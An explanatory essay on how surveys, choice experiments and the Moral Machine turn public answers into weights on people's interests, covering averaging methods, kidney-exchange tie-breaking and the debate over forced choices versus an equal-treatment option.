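# Asking the public whose interests should count for more: surveys, deliberation and AI

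## How a survey turns answers into weights on people

In surveys of distributive preferences, members of the public judge how much a benefit to one person should count against the same benefit to someone else. Health economists have run most of these surveys, because a health service with a fixed budget cannot buy every treatment and so must, in effect, choose between patients. Other researchers have asked similar questions about machines, most famously in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. In principle, an AI system might use such answers to decide whose interests to favour. Researchers usually want to derive a weight from the answers. If a child has a weight of 2 relative to an adult, one extra year of life for the child counts as much as one extra year for each of two adults.

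People sometimes answer differently when the form of the question changes. In 2023 an 18-year-old Australian woman worked through one of these surveys aloud with an interviewer. When choosing between treatment programmes, she favoured 12-year-olds over 55-year-olds, and 22-year-olds over 55-year-olds. When asked to pick a general rule, she wanted everyone treated equally. She did not think she had contradicted herself. She explained that "children" stops at about 18 or 20, while "adults" takes in everyone older, a much larger group. *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value of…* (De Silva, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reports her answers among 41 such interviews.

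Her general rule is a professed principle, and the order her choices put the patients in is an implied ranking. A health service that wanted to respect her opinion would have to decide which to follow, or whether either is a good enough guide to how much other people's lives should count.

### Views, interests and weights

Before anyone can calculate a weight, someone has to decide whose views to collect and whose interests to count. These are separate decisions, and neither determines how much weight each interest gets.

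The people who answer a survey can be very different from the people whose interests it covers, as the Australian survey behind the interviews shows. *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains…* (Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 2,098 people aged 16 and over on patients as young as one month. Infants' interests therefore counted, but infants and everyone else under 16 had no say and depended on older respondents to think of them.

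Prisoners are in a similar position. Devlin, Shah and Buckingham (2017), in *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences…*, note that studies of this kind commonly leave out people in institutions. In one English study, this happened because the sample was drawn at random from residential addresses, not because anyone had judged that prisoners' opinions should not matter. The health service still has to value prisoners' treatment when they fall ill.

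Researchers also remove people after the survey. Of 3,898 people who opened the Australian survey, 1,565 gave up, nearly all of them during a compulsory six-minute video. Another 313 finished but failed a check on attention or consistency, and the researchers let 37 of these back in because they had written thoughtful comments. Most such checks are hard to object to, but some are less clear-cut. Devlin and colleagues recall respondents in an earlier study who scored "dead" at both 100, for heaven, and 0, for hell. The answers meant something to the people who gave them, but the researchers could not use them. Devlin and colleagues compare excluding such answers to throwing out a spoiled ballot paper.

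### The unit of benefit

Results from most of the health surveys are used in calculations based on the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. A year in a state that people value at half of full health counts as 0.5 QALYs, so a treatment that lifts a patient from 0.5 to 0.75 for four years yields one QALY. The values for the states come from a separate survey, in which members of the general public, not patients, imagine living in them.

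Economists then add up the gains:

total value = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Here q is the number of QALYs a patient gains and w is the weight on that patient. By default, every w is 1, so a QALY has the same value whoever receives it. Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol for a mixed methods Person Trade…*, point out that the method does not require this. The weights could vary with a patient's age, severity of illness, lifestyle or social role.

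Patients with equal weights can still get different priority, because their treatments bring different gains. Suppose one treatment gives a 20-year-old 40 more healthy years and another gives a 75-year-old five. With both weights at 1, the younger patient's treatment is worth eight times as much, even though youth gets no extra weight. A survey that aims to find a weight on age therefore has to hold the gain fixed and vary only the patient's age, though respondents do not always treat the gains as equal.

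### Attitude questions

The simplest tool is the attitude question, which asks respondents to choose the general statement closest to their view. In the Australian survey, they could say that children should have priority, that adults should, or that "priority should be the same regardless of age". The researchers report the share of respondents who chose each statement.

These answers do not produce a weight. If 60% of a sample wanted priority for children, that result would be consistent with a weight of either 1.1 or 10. Respondents who choose equality also do not have to give anything up, because no programme goes unfunded as a result. Some people De Silva and colleagues interviewed thought the statements were about access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and one answered that "the fight should be to get more resources". That is a reasonable view of a health system, but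 it does not help decide how to divide a fixed budget.

The categories are also coarse. None of them fits a person who would put a 10-year-old ahead of a 55-year-old, and a 40-year-old ahead of a newborn. But an attitude question is the only one of the three instruments that states a rule and lets people accept or reject it.

### The person trade-off

In a person trade-off, respondents say how many people of one kind would have to receive a benefit for it to be worth the same as giving that benefit to a fixed number of another kind. In the Australian version, the respondent advises a health official who can fund programme A or programme B. The programmes differ only in their patients' ages. They cost the same, have the same effects on carers and on people's incomes, and give their patients an identical gain, such as two more years of life.

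The questions then go like this:

1. Each programme treats 100 patients. Say the respondent chooses the children.
2. The children's programme shrinks to 50, against 100 adults. She now chooses the adults.
3. It grows to 75 children. She goes back to the children.
4. It falls to 60. She chooses the adults.

Her point of indifference lies somewhere between 60 and 75 children, and the researchers take the midpoint, 67.5. The weight is the ratio of the two groups at that point:

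weight on a child = number of adults ÷ number of children

For her this is 100 ÷ 67.5, or about 1.48. The researchers always shrink the group the respondent prefers rather than enlarge the other, because a group cannot shrink below one patient but could grow without limit.

In *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, respondents filled in the equalising number themselves. This saves questions, but Peasgood and colleagues say in their 2024 protocol that people in earlier pilots generally found it difficult. Other researchers keep the number of people fixed and vary the size of the benefit. In *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, if a respondent is indifferent between 10 QALYs for a reference patient and x QALYs for another patient, the other patient's weight is 10/x, so the weight is 2 if 5 QALYs are enough.

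The method assumes that benefits to separate people add up, so that enough small groups of adults will eventually outweigh a group of children. Respondents who reject that assumption cannot express their objection by giving a number. The method also focuses respondents on one attribute. A respondent who sees only ages may give age more importance than she would if she also knew who was sickest, so Peasgood and colleagues suggest that a trade-off on age alone may show the strongest age preference that researchers would find.

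### Averaging the answers

One person's ratio is easy to interpret, but a policy needs a single figure for the population, and that figure depends on how the ratios are combined. An invented survey with five respondents illustrates this.

| Respondents | Judged equal | Weight on a child | Score for a child | Score for an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 50 children and 100 adults | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
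| One | 100 children and 100 adults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 100 children and 50 adults | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The plain mean of the five weights on a child relative to an adult is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 5, which is 1.5. If the analyst instead averages the weights on an adult relative to a child, which are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, the mean is 0.9, which implies a child weight of only 1.11. The same five people's answers therefore give different results depending on which group the analyst puts in the numerator.

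The ratio of means avoids this. Each respondent's preferred group scores 1 and the other group scores the fraction in the table. The mean score is 0.9 for a child and 0.7 for an adult, so a child's weight relative to an adult's is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 1.29. Dividing 0.7 by 0.9 gives 0.78, which is the same result expressed as an adult's weight relative to a child's. The median, the middle of the five weights when ranked, is 2. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five weights multiplied together, is 1.32.

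The same answers therefore give a child a weight of 1.29, 1.5 or 2, even though one respondent in five would weight children and adults equally and another one in five would favour adults.

Strong opinions widen the gaps between the figures. Suppose one of the three who favour children would treat a single child before 100 adults. Strictly, she has no ratio, because she hasn't reached a point where the two groups matter equally to her. Under the Australian rules, the researchers place that point at half a child, which makes her weight for children 200. The mean of the ratios rises to 41.1. The ratio of means moves only to 1.50, because every score must lie between 0 and 1, and the median stays at 2.

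Devlin and colleagues argue that choosing among averages is an ethical matter that data cannot settle. They cite a 1985 British study of what people would pay for a lower risk of death, in which the mean implied a value of £1.43 million and the median £500,000. The study's researchers warned that a policy based on the mean would let a minority with very high values impose their preferences on an unwilling majority, and suggested that the median might be more democratic. But the median discards most of what people said about the strength of their preferences, which the mean takes into account.

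Devlin and colleagues propose that an average should respect the majority, give each person's preferences equal weight and exclude as few people as possible. These aims can conflict. In the invented survey, a majority supports a weight of 2, but only the median gives that result. In the 2026 results, Peasgood and colleagues conclude that no average gives every respondent equal influence, though they still prefer the ratio of means. People can't simply vote on which average to use because, as Devlin and colleagues observe, they would first have to agree on how to count the votes.

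### Choice experiments

A conjoint or discrete choice experiment varies several attributes at once. The researchers pick the attributes, such as age, dependent children and years of life to gain, and generate many pairs of patients who differ on them. Each respondent sees a handful of pairs and chooses one patient from each. The Moral Machine had this design too. A statistical model then estimates how much each attribute moved the choices. The usual one is

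ln[P(A)/P(B)] = Σ b(A − B)

where P(A) is the probability that a respondent chooses patient A and P(B) the probability that she chooses patient B. The sum runs over the attributes. For each attribute one takes the difference between the two patients and multiplies it by a coefficient b, which the model estimates from the choices.

In another invented case, b is 0.4 for each dependent child and 0.05 for each year of life gained. Patient A has two dependent children and would gain 10 years. Patient B has none and would gain 20. The sum is 0.4 × 2 + 0.05 × (10 − 20) = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The odds of choosing A are e to the power 0.3, about 1.35 to 1, so respondents choose A about 57% of the time. Dividing 0.4 by 0.05 shows that one dependent child counts as much as eight years of life gained.

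That rate is more reliable than the percentage. If respondents had answered with less random error, both coefficients might have been twice as large. A would then have won about 65% of the time, but the rate would still have been eight years for a child.

It is also a different kind of quantity from a trade-off weight. A weight of 2 doubles the patient's gain, adding one year to a gain of one year and 20 years to a gain of 20. In this simple model, each child adds eight years' worth of priority whatever the size of the treatment's effect. Using the result in a sum of weighted QALYs requires a further conversion, which can be done in more than one way.

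The method's great advantage is that it can compare age with parenthood or severity on one scale, but it loses information about individuals. A 57% result could mean that 57 people in 100 firmly favour parents and 43 firmly do not, or that all 100 are close to undecided. A coefficient of zero could mean that nobody cares about an attribute, or that two equal groups have strong, opposite preferences that cancel out. More elaborate models can separate some of these cases, but they need more answers from each person. Peasgood and colleagues saw this as a reason to prefer the person trade-off for the Australian project. They wanted to compare each respondent's choices with her own stated rule, and a choice experiment would not have given them a weight for each respondent. They also expected people interviewed about their reasons to drift away from the topic of age if several other attributes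 were changing on the screen.

### Why "revealed" is the wrong word

Economists call a preference "revealed" when an observer infers it from real behaviour, such as what people pay for a safer car, and "stated" when people give it in answer to a survey. Devlin and colleagues class choices between hypothetical options as stated preferences. Researchers who use them have to assume that people would do what they say they would do. Reports of these experiments often say that the choices "reveal" what people value, which is a newer and looser use of the term.

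*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* is a recent example of the looser use. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave Americans, and a language model, pairs of invented life stories and asked which life each would prefer. Nobody received the life they chose. The implied ranking of a patient of 12 over a patient of 55 is also hypothetical. We may learn more from it than from a general rule, because the respondent had to give something up on paper, but no patient went without treatment. If we call the choice "revealed" and the rule merely "stated", we assume in advance that the choice is more honest.

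Real behaviour is an imperfect guide too. Abdel Haq and colleagues mention the practice of inferring the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but the result depends on who takes such jobs and how well they understand very small risks. *Social value of a childhood QALY* (2026) examines revealed preferences in the strict sense, using Australian decisions on drug funding from 2005 to 2023. Treatments for children were more likely to be recommended, even after the analysis allowed for cost-effectiveness, severity and several other factors. This is good evidence about the people who advise the government on drugs, but the public did not make those recommendations.

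### People who will not rank

All three instruments work poorly for a respondent who objects to ranking people at all. An attitude question at least lets her say that everyone should have the same priority, whereas a forced choice makes her favour one side. If she answers a choice experiment by tossing a coin, her answers pull every coefficient towards zero, including the one on years of life, and researchers cannot tell them from random clicking.

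Some researchers therefore add an equal-treatment option. The Australian team gave it to a random half of its respondents, and about 27% of those who had it put neither age group first on one of the life-extension questions. De Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 people with the option on the screen, and four used it every time. A 42-year-old woman said of weighing one life against another, "I wouldn't want it done to me", and an 86-year-old woman objected to taking any part in such a "ridiculous, unnecessary decision". Ten interviewees were uncomfortable but chose anyway, and one said it made her feel like a bad person.

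It is less clear what the option measures. Earlier researchers tended to distrust it. Nord and colleagues, whom the 2024 protocol quotes, feared that some people would choose equal entitlement to avoid a hard choice, and thought such answers would not help much with real budgets. Damschroder and colleagues suggested that respondents might also choose the option because they think nobody should ever make such choices, don't understand the task, or want to finish the survey quickly. Peasgood and colleagues accept all this but insist that having no preference between age groups is a legitimate view.

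As a check, respondents who call two groups of 100 equal then see a choice between 100 patients and 75. Someone who thinks everyone has the same weight should now choose the 100, since more people benefit. Someone who still has no preference may be hurrying, or may believe that neither group should come first whatever the numbers, like the respondent who would not decide between age groups "irrespective of the size of that group". Refusing to use weights is different from giving everyone a weight of 1. But the averages are calculated without the follow-up answers, so both positions are counted as a 1.

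The forced-choice version can record that a respondent gives children and adults equal weight. Someone who reluctantly picks 100 children over 100 adults, then switches to the adults as soon as there are more of them, gets a weight of 1. But no sequence of answers can show that a respondent thinks the numbers should not decide.

Leaving these people out is no more neutral than coding them as a 1. In the invented survey of five, dropping the one respondent who wanted equality raises the ratio of means from 1.29 to 1.40.

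## The view that the public's choices should set the weights

People who want the public's choices to set the weights start from the fact that a hospital with one kidney has to choose between two patients, even though a survey respondent can refuse to rank them. Anyone who allocates a scarce treatment has to apply some set of weights, and giving every patient a weight of 1 is one such set, so the question is who should choose the weights.

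At present, committees often set the weights. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) describe how committees set these weights ad hoc, and often opaquely. One American policy takes account of which hospital registered the patient. The health economist Erik Nord has long argued that a treatment's value to society depends on how the public weighs one patient's gain against another's, and he promoted the person trade-off as a way to find out. His suspicion of the equal-treatment option is consistent with this view.

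Supporters of this view also think that concrete cases are more informative than principles. Philosophers have argued about principles for centuries without agreeing on any that a programmer could use. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) propose instead to collect many people's judgements on particular dilemmas and combine them into an "approximation as agreed upon by society", a phrase they take from earlier work on fairness in machine learning. They also cite a suggestion that the combination could be morally better than any one person's judgement, because individual mistakes would cancel out. That works for mistakes that point in different directions, but if most respondents share a prejudice, adding more respondents only measures the prejudice more precisely.

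The third argument is that ethical rules for machines need public acceptance to work. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, point out that even if ethicists agreed on how a self-driving car should behave, their agreement would be useless if the public disliked the result and refused to buy the cars. This gives a manufacturer a reason to find out what people think, and perhaps to explain itself better, but it does not show that people are right. Awad and his colleagues say that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy, and ask only that policymakers take notice of them. Noothigattu and colleagues go further and use the preferences to make the decision. Some AI developers have since consulted the public on how their models should behave.

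### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan, Jean-François Bonnefon and their colleagues put the Moral Machine online in June 2016. Visitors to the website decide which of two groups a self-driving car will kill when its brakes fail. Each group has between one and five members, drawn from 20 kinds of character, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The published analysis covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

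Visitors worked through the dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each session included two dilemmas for each of six dimensions (species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status) and one random dilemma. The software also varied three other dimensions in every dilemma: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This design allowed about 26 million different dilemmas.

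The design affects what the results mean. In the age dilemmas, the two groups were the same size and had the same mix of sexes, so two boys might face two elderly men. In the dilemmas about numbers, one side had the same characters as the other plus some extra ones. Respondents who spared the larger group therefore never had to give up a child to save several adults.

The researchers measured each preference by its average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) lists among the most common measures in this kind of research. It is the average change in the probability that a respondent chooses an option when one attribute changes and the others vary as they do in the experiment. Because the software assigned attributes at random, the calculation is close to a simple subtraction:

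effect of youth = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared

The result for age was 0.49, the difference between the shares of times visitors spared the younger and older groups. Visitors had to spare exactly one group in each age dilemma, so the two shares add up to 1. They spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The researchers compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals, because passengers cannot jaywalk.

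| Dimension | Side that respondents favoured | Overall strength | Differences between groups of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Strong | Much weaker in the Southern group |
| Number | More lives over fewer | Strong | Stronger in individualistic cultures |
| Age | Young over elderly | Strong | Much weaker in the Eastern group, stronger in the Southern |
| Law | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Moderate | Similar in all three groups |
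| Social status | Executives over homeless people | Weaker but clear | Much weaker in the Eastern group, stronger in the Southern |
| Fitness | Athletes over large people | Weaker but clear | Strong in the Southern group |
| Gender | Women over men | Weaker but clear | Strong in the Southern group |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | Similar in all three groups |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | Weakest | |

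The researchers also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest, and the criminal ranked between the dog and the cat.

None of these figures is a weight, because no one asked visitors how many elderly people they would sacrifice for one child. Visitors also had to favour one side, and the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later challenged the results on this point. The website let visitors say how important they thought each of the nine dimensions was to them. Those answers would have been useful for comparing visitors' stated principles with their choices, but Awad and colleagues left them out of their article.

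The country groups in the table come from a statistical analysis of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists mainly of Latin America, together with France and some former French territories. A manufacturer that followed local preferences would have to sell cars that protected the young less in Japan than in France. One that used the global average would impose on each country a compromise that few respondents there had chosen.

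Some differences between countries raise a harder problem for the view. Respondents in countries with more unequal incomes tended to favour executives over homeless people more strongly, with a correlation of 0.41. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may influence people's moral preferences. If so, cars programmed with each country's preferences would protect homeless people least where they are already worst off.

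The age result also conflicts with official guidance. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not say the commission was wrong, but they warn that governments following its rule will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

Participants were people who came across a popular website and wanted to play. Among the 492,921 who filled in an optional survey about themselves, most were men, most had been to college, and many were in their twenties and thirties. Their preferences did not differ much by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion, and no such group reversed any of the nine preferences. The researchers also reweighted the American answers to match the census bureau's figures on sex, age, income and education. Every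 effect except the small one for pedestrians kept its direction and rank. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for the absence of people who never wanted to answer such questions. The researchers say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies want.

### Turning answers into votes

Awad described the Moral Machine as a purely descriptive project, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). Yet he, Dsouza and Rahwan were also among the researchers who used its data to build a system that makes decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, whom they call voters, and proceeded in four steps:

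1. They collected each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. They fitted a separate statistical model to each voter.
3. They averaged the 1.3 million models into one.
4. They used the averaged model to choose an outcome in any new dilemma.

The models describe each outcome by 23 features. Twenty are counts of the different kinds of character, and the others are the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has a coefficient for every feature, and these give each outcome a score, as in other choice experiments. The formula for a choice is:

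P(voter chooses x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If x is ahead by 1, it is about 84%.

The third step averages the models into a single list of 23 coefficients, because a car with a split second to act can't run over a million models. In the fourth step, the car picks the outcome that scores highest under those coefficients. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once the averaged model stands in for the voters, this outcome wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The system is meant only for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

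To test the averaging, the researchers simulated a vote by drawing voters at random and letting their individual models choose. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as the simulated vote 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how well the average represents the individual models, but the evidence that those models represent the people is weaker. In tests on artificial voters, whose true preferences the researchers knew, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors supplied about 14 each.

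The researchers accept that visitors may have been poorly informed or may not have thought for long, but they expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out. They also point to a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered as many as 100 questions, and models of these voters predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. However, these voters had a direct stake in the outcome, so the project tested a different idea from letting the general public decide.

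### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues used surveyed weights only to break ties in kidney exchange. A kidney exchange's algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Sometimes several sets produce that number, and an ordinary algorithm picks one arbitrarily. The researchers' algorithm uses the public's preferences to choose between them.

They began by asking which attributes should count. They recruited 100 people online, who each listed four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age appeared on the first list 80 times and on the second 10 times. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, appeared 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9 times. The researchers kept only these three because the numbers dropped sharply for the fourth attribute, dependants, which appeared 18 and 5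 times. Most participants did not consider race an acceptable attribute to use.

This step gives respondents a say in which attributes are considered, whereas the Moral Machine's researchers decided for its visitors that fitness and social status would be included. But the counts depend on which attributes respondents thought of. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count, and Freedman and colleagues accept that more people might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly.

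A second group of 289 people then chose between patients who differed in age, in how much they drank before diagnosis and in whether they had skin cancer in remission. With two versions of each attribute there are eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and every respondent judged all 28. The researchers converted the 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(respondent chooses i over j) = score of i ÷ (score of i + score of j)

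| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
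| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores in the last column are for predicting how often respondents would choose one patient over another, and are not weights in the sense of a person trade-off. The first patient's score is about 14 times the fourth's, so the model predicts that respondents would choose the 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 70-year-old about 93% of the time. They might do so even if nearly all of them thought the younger patient's claim only slightly stronger. Noothigattu and colleagues regard this as arguably the main limitation of the kidney study.

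Freedman and colleagues knew of this problem, so they used the scores only to break ties. They had never asked whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. Their algorithm first treats all patients as equal and finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks, from the solutions that reach that number, the one whose patients have the highest total score. A solution that treats three people is therefore always chosen over one that treats two, whatever the patients' scores.

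The researchers compared this algorithm with the ordinary one in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 61.7% of the patients who joined the exchange. The ordinary algorithm matched every kind of patient at about the same rate, while the new one matched the patients at the top of the table nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the change was among pairs in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. These pairs are hard to match, so whether they get a transplant often depends on how the algorithm breaks a tie.

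The researchers then replaced the scores with numbers running from 1 down to 0.993, which kept the order but almost removed the gaps. The matches hardly changed, so when weights only break ties, the algorithm needs little more than an implied ranking. The disputes over means and medians then lose most of their importance, though the order still matters a great deal to an elderly patient with blood type O.

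Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their results in a real kidney exchange. Their respondents may not represent the public and had no expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. The method also assumes that people would choose the same way if asked again, but later studies of choices between kidney patients cast doubt on this.

### When the average points against the majority

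The Moral Machine's results are reported as average marginal component effects, which cannot by themselves establish what most people want. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that such an effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent is perfectly consistent, because it combines how many people favour an attribute with how strongly the attribute drives their choices.

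Suppose five respondents choose between two patients, each young or old, with or without dependent children. Three respondents always choose a parent over a non-parent, and choose the older patient if both or neither are parents. The other two always choose a young patient over an old one, and consider parenthood only if both patients are the same age.

| Respondents | Their order, from first to last | Effect of youth |
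|---|---|---|
| Three | Old parent, young parent, old non-parent, young non-parent | −0.25 |
| Two | Young parent, young non-parent, old parent, old non-parent | +0.50 |

To calculate the effects, let each patient face an opponent drawn at random from the same four kinds, and count an identical opponent as half a win. A respondent's first choice then wins 87.5% of the time, the second 62.5%, the third 37.5% and the last 12.5%. For the two who put youth first, young patients win 75% of the time on average and old patients 25%, a difference of +0.50. For the other three, the figures are 37.5% and 62.5%, a difference of −0.25. The average over all five is:

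(3 × −0.25 + 2 × 0.50) ÷ 5 = +0.05

Being young therefore raises a patient's chances by five percentage points, although three of the five respondents would choose the older of two otherwise identical patients.

Defenders of the measure reply that it was meant to estimate an attribute's average effect on choices, not the number of people who prefer it. Real options nearly always differ in several ways at once, so an attribute that people care about only slightly will seldom change what they choose, and the average effect reflects this. In an election between candidates like these patients, replacing an old candidate with a young one would gain five points of the vote on average, which a campaign manager would want to know. Counting only how many people prefer the old would give a misleading idea of the result.

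This is a good answer for predicting elections, or perhaps car sales. It's less convincing for setting weights, because the strength it measures depends on which other attributes the researchers include. If they remove parenthood from the example, the three respondents have only age to consider. The effect of youth becomes −0.5 for each of them and stays at +0.5 for the other two, so the average is −0.1 and the group now appears to favour the old, though nobody's opinions have changed.

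How much this weakens the Moral Machine's findings depends on the size of the effect. One respondent can contribute at most +1 to the average, by sparing the younger group every time. If respondents count equally, an average of 0.49 therefore requires at least 49% of them to favour the young, and the share could be that low only if everyone else were almost indifferent. A majority very likely favours the young. But an effect of 0.1 could come from one respondent in ten, so the smaller preferences, such as those for women, athletes and executives, are much weaker evidence of what most people want.

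The voting system is open to the same objection, since averaging coefficients also lets strong preferences outweigh weak ones. Its designers' own test is somewhat reassuring, because the averaged model disagreed with their simulated vote, which is a simple majority vote when there are only two options, in just 1.8% of the test dilemmas.

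## The view that people mean it when they say everyone counts equally

Every Moral Machine result, whether researchers report it as an average or a majority, comes from people who had to let one group die. A visitor who thought a car should never choose between men and women still had to pick, and the researchers counted her answer as a preference about gender. Critics think this method produces rankings that the respondents themselves would reject. If most people say that everyone should count equally, these critics would accept that they mean it.

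One reason is that a forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference. Another is that people can have a bias that they would not accept as a rule. An employer who discovers that she rates taller applicants more highly would still be surprised if a colleague wrote height into the hiring policy. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) makes this point with race. If the Moral Machine had made its visitors choose between black and white people, the combined answers might well have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean that people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race. Bigman and Gray think the same is true of age, sex and class.

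The comparison is persuasive partly because so few people would defend race as a criterion. Age is a less clear case, because most participants in the kidney study thought a policy ought to consider age but not race. They were saying what the rule should be, so it is hard to dismiss their answers as a bias they would disown.

Race also poses a problem for anyone who wants the public's choices to set the weights. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving race and ethnicity out of the Moral Machine was an ethical choice. Once the designers remove the prejudices they find unacceptable, the results no longer describe the culture accurately, and nobody has given an ethical justification for what remains.

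### What people chose when equality was an option

Bigman and Gray tested their suspicion in three studies in 2019. For the first, they recruited online samples in the United States and Britain that roughly matched each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. They excluded 647 people who failed at least one of three attention checks, which left 2,352. The respondents answered eight questions about how self-driving cars should be programmed, each about a single attribute, such as age. One asked whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The researchers randomly assigned 1,129 respondents to choose between only those two answers, while the other 1,223 could also say that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

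When forced to choose, 87.7% of respondents saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the corresponding figures for age and for the number of people saved, and those from a second study in which Bigman and Gray changed the wording.

| Attribute | Favoured side when forced | Chose equal treatment, study 1 | Chose equal treatment, study 2 |
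|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women, 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age | Children, 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number | More people, 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

When forced to choose, similarly large majorities favored women and children. Once respondents could choose equality, only about 2% still wanted cars to consider gender, but nearly 23% still wanted them to consider age. Someone who saw only the forced answers could not have predicted this difference.

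Because Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two versions at random, we can estimate how many would change their answer. When people could choose equal treatment, 22.2% saved the children, compared with 96.1% when they could not. So about 74 people in every 100 would save the children if they had to choose, but would prefer the car to ignore age. These positions are consistent, since people may see youth as a tie-breaker when a choice is unavoidable and still not want it in the car's program.

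Bigman and Gray say that their forced answers closely match the Moral Machine's. The preferences do run in the same direction, but their size can differ a great deal. The Moral Machine's effect for gender was 0.12, which means that visitors spared the female group about 56% of the time, compared with 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's forced answers. The Moral Machine's visitors also had other grounds for deciding, such as who was crossing legally, so the randomized comparison within study 1 is better evidence about forced choice than a comparison between study 1 and the Moral Machine.

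The second study addressed the obvious objection that the equal option was the only one that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray asked 843 Americans from an online panel the same questions, but the equal option now said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose it for gender, fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The main exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people crossing legally.

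In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. This result is useful because respondents were judging a whole policy, as a regulator would. But the second car combined several kinds of discrimination, so someone who wanted to protect children but was appalled by the idea of protecting the rich would have had to reject it. The result therefore doesn't show how many people would reject a car that used age alone.

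### The reply from the Moral Machine's researchers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), accept that their method gave visitors no way to say that an attribute should not count, but argue that visitors could still have ignored it. Every dilemma involved at least two moral dimensions, so a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided using another dimension. If millions had done this, age would have ranked last among the nine preferences, but it ranked near the top.

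This assumes that people who want an attribute ignored will ignore it when they have to choose. Bigman and Gray's first study suggests that they don't. Of those who would have chosen to treat children and elderly people equally, nearly all saved the children when that option was not available.

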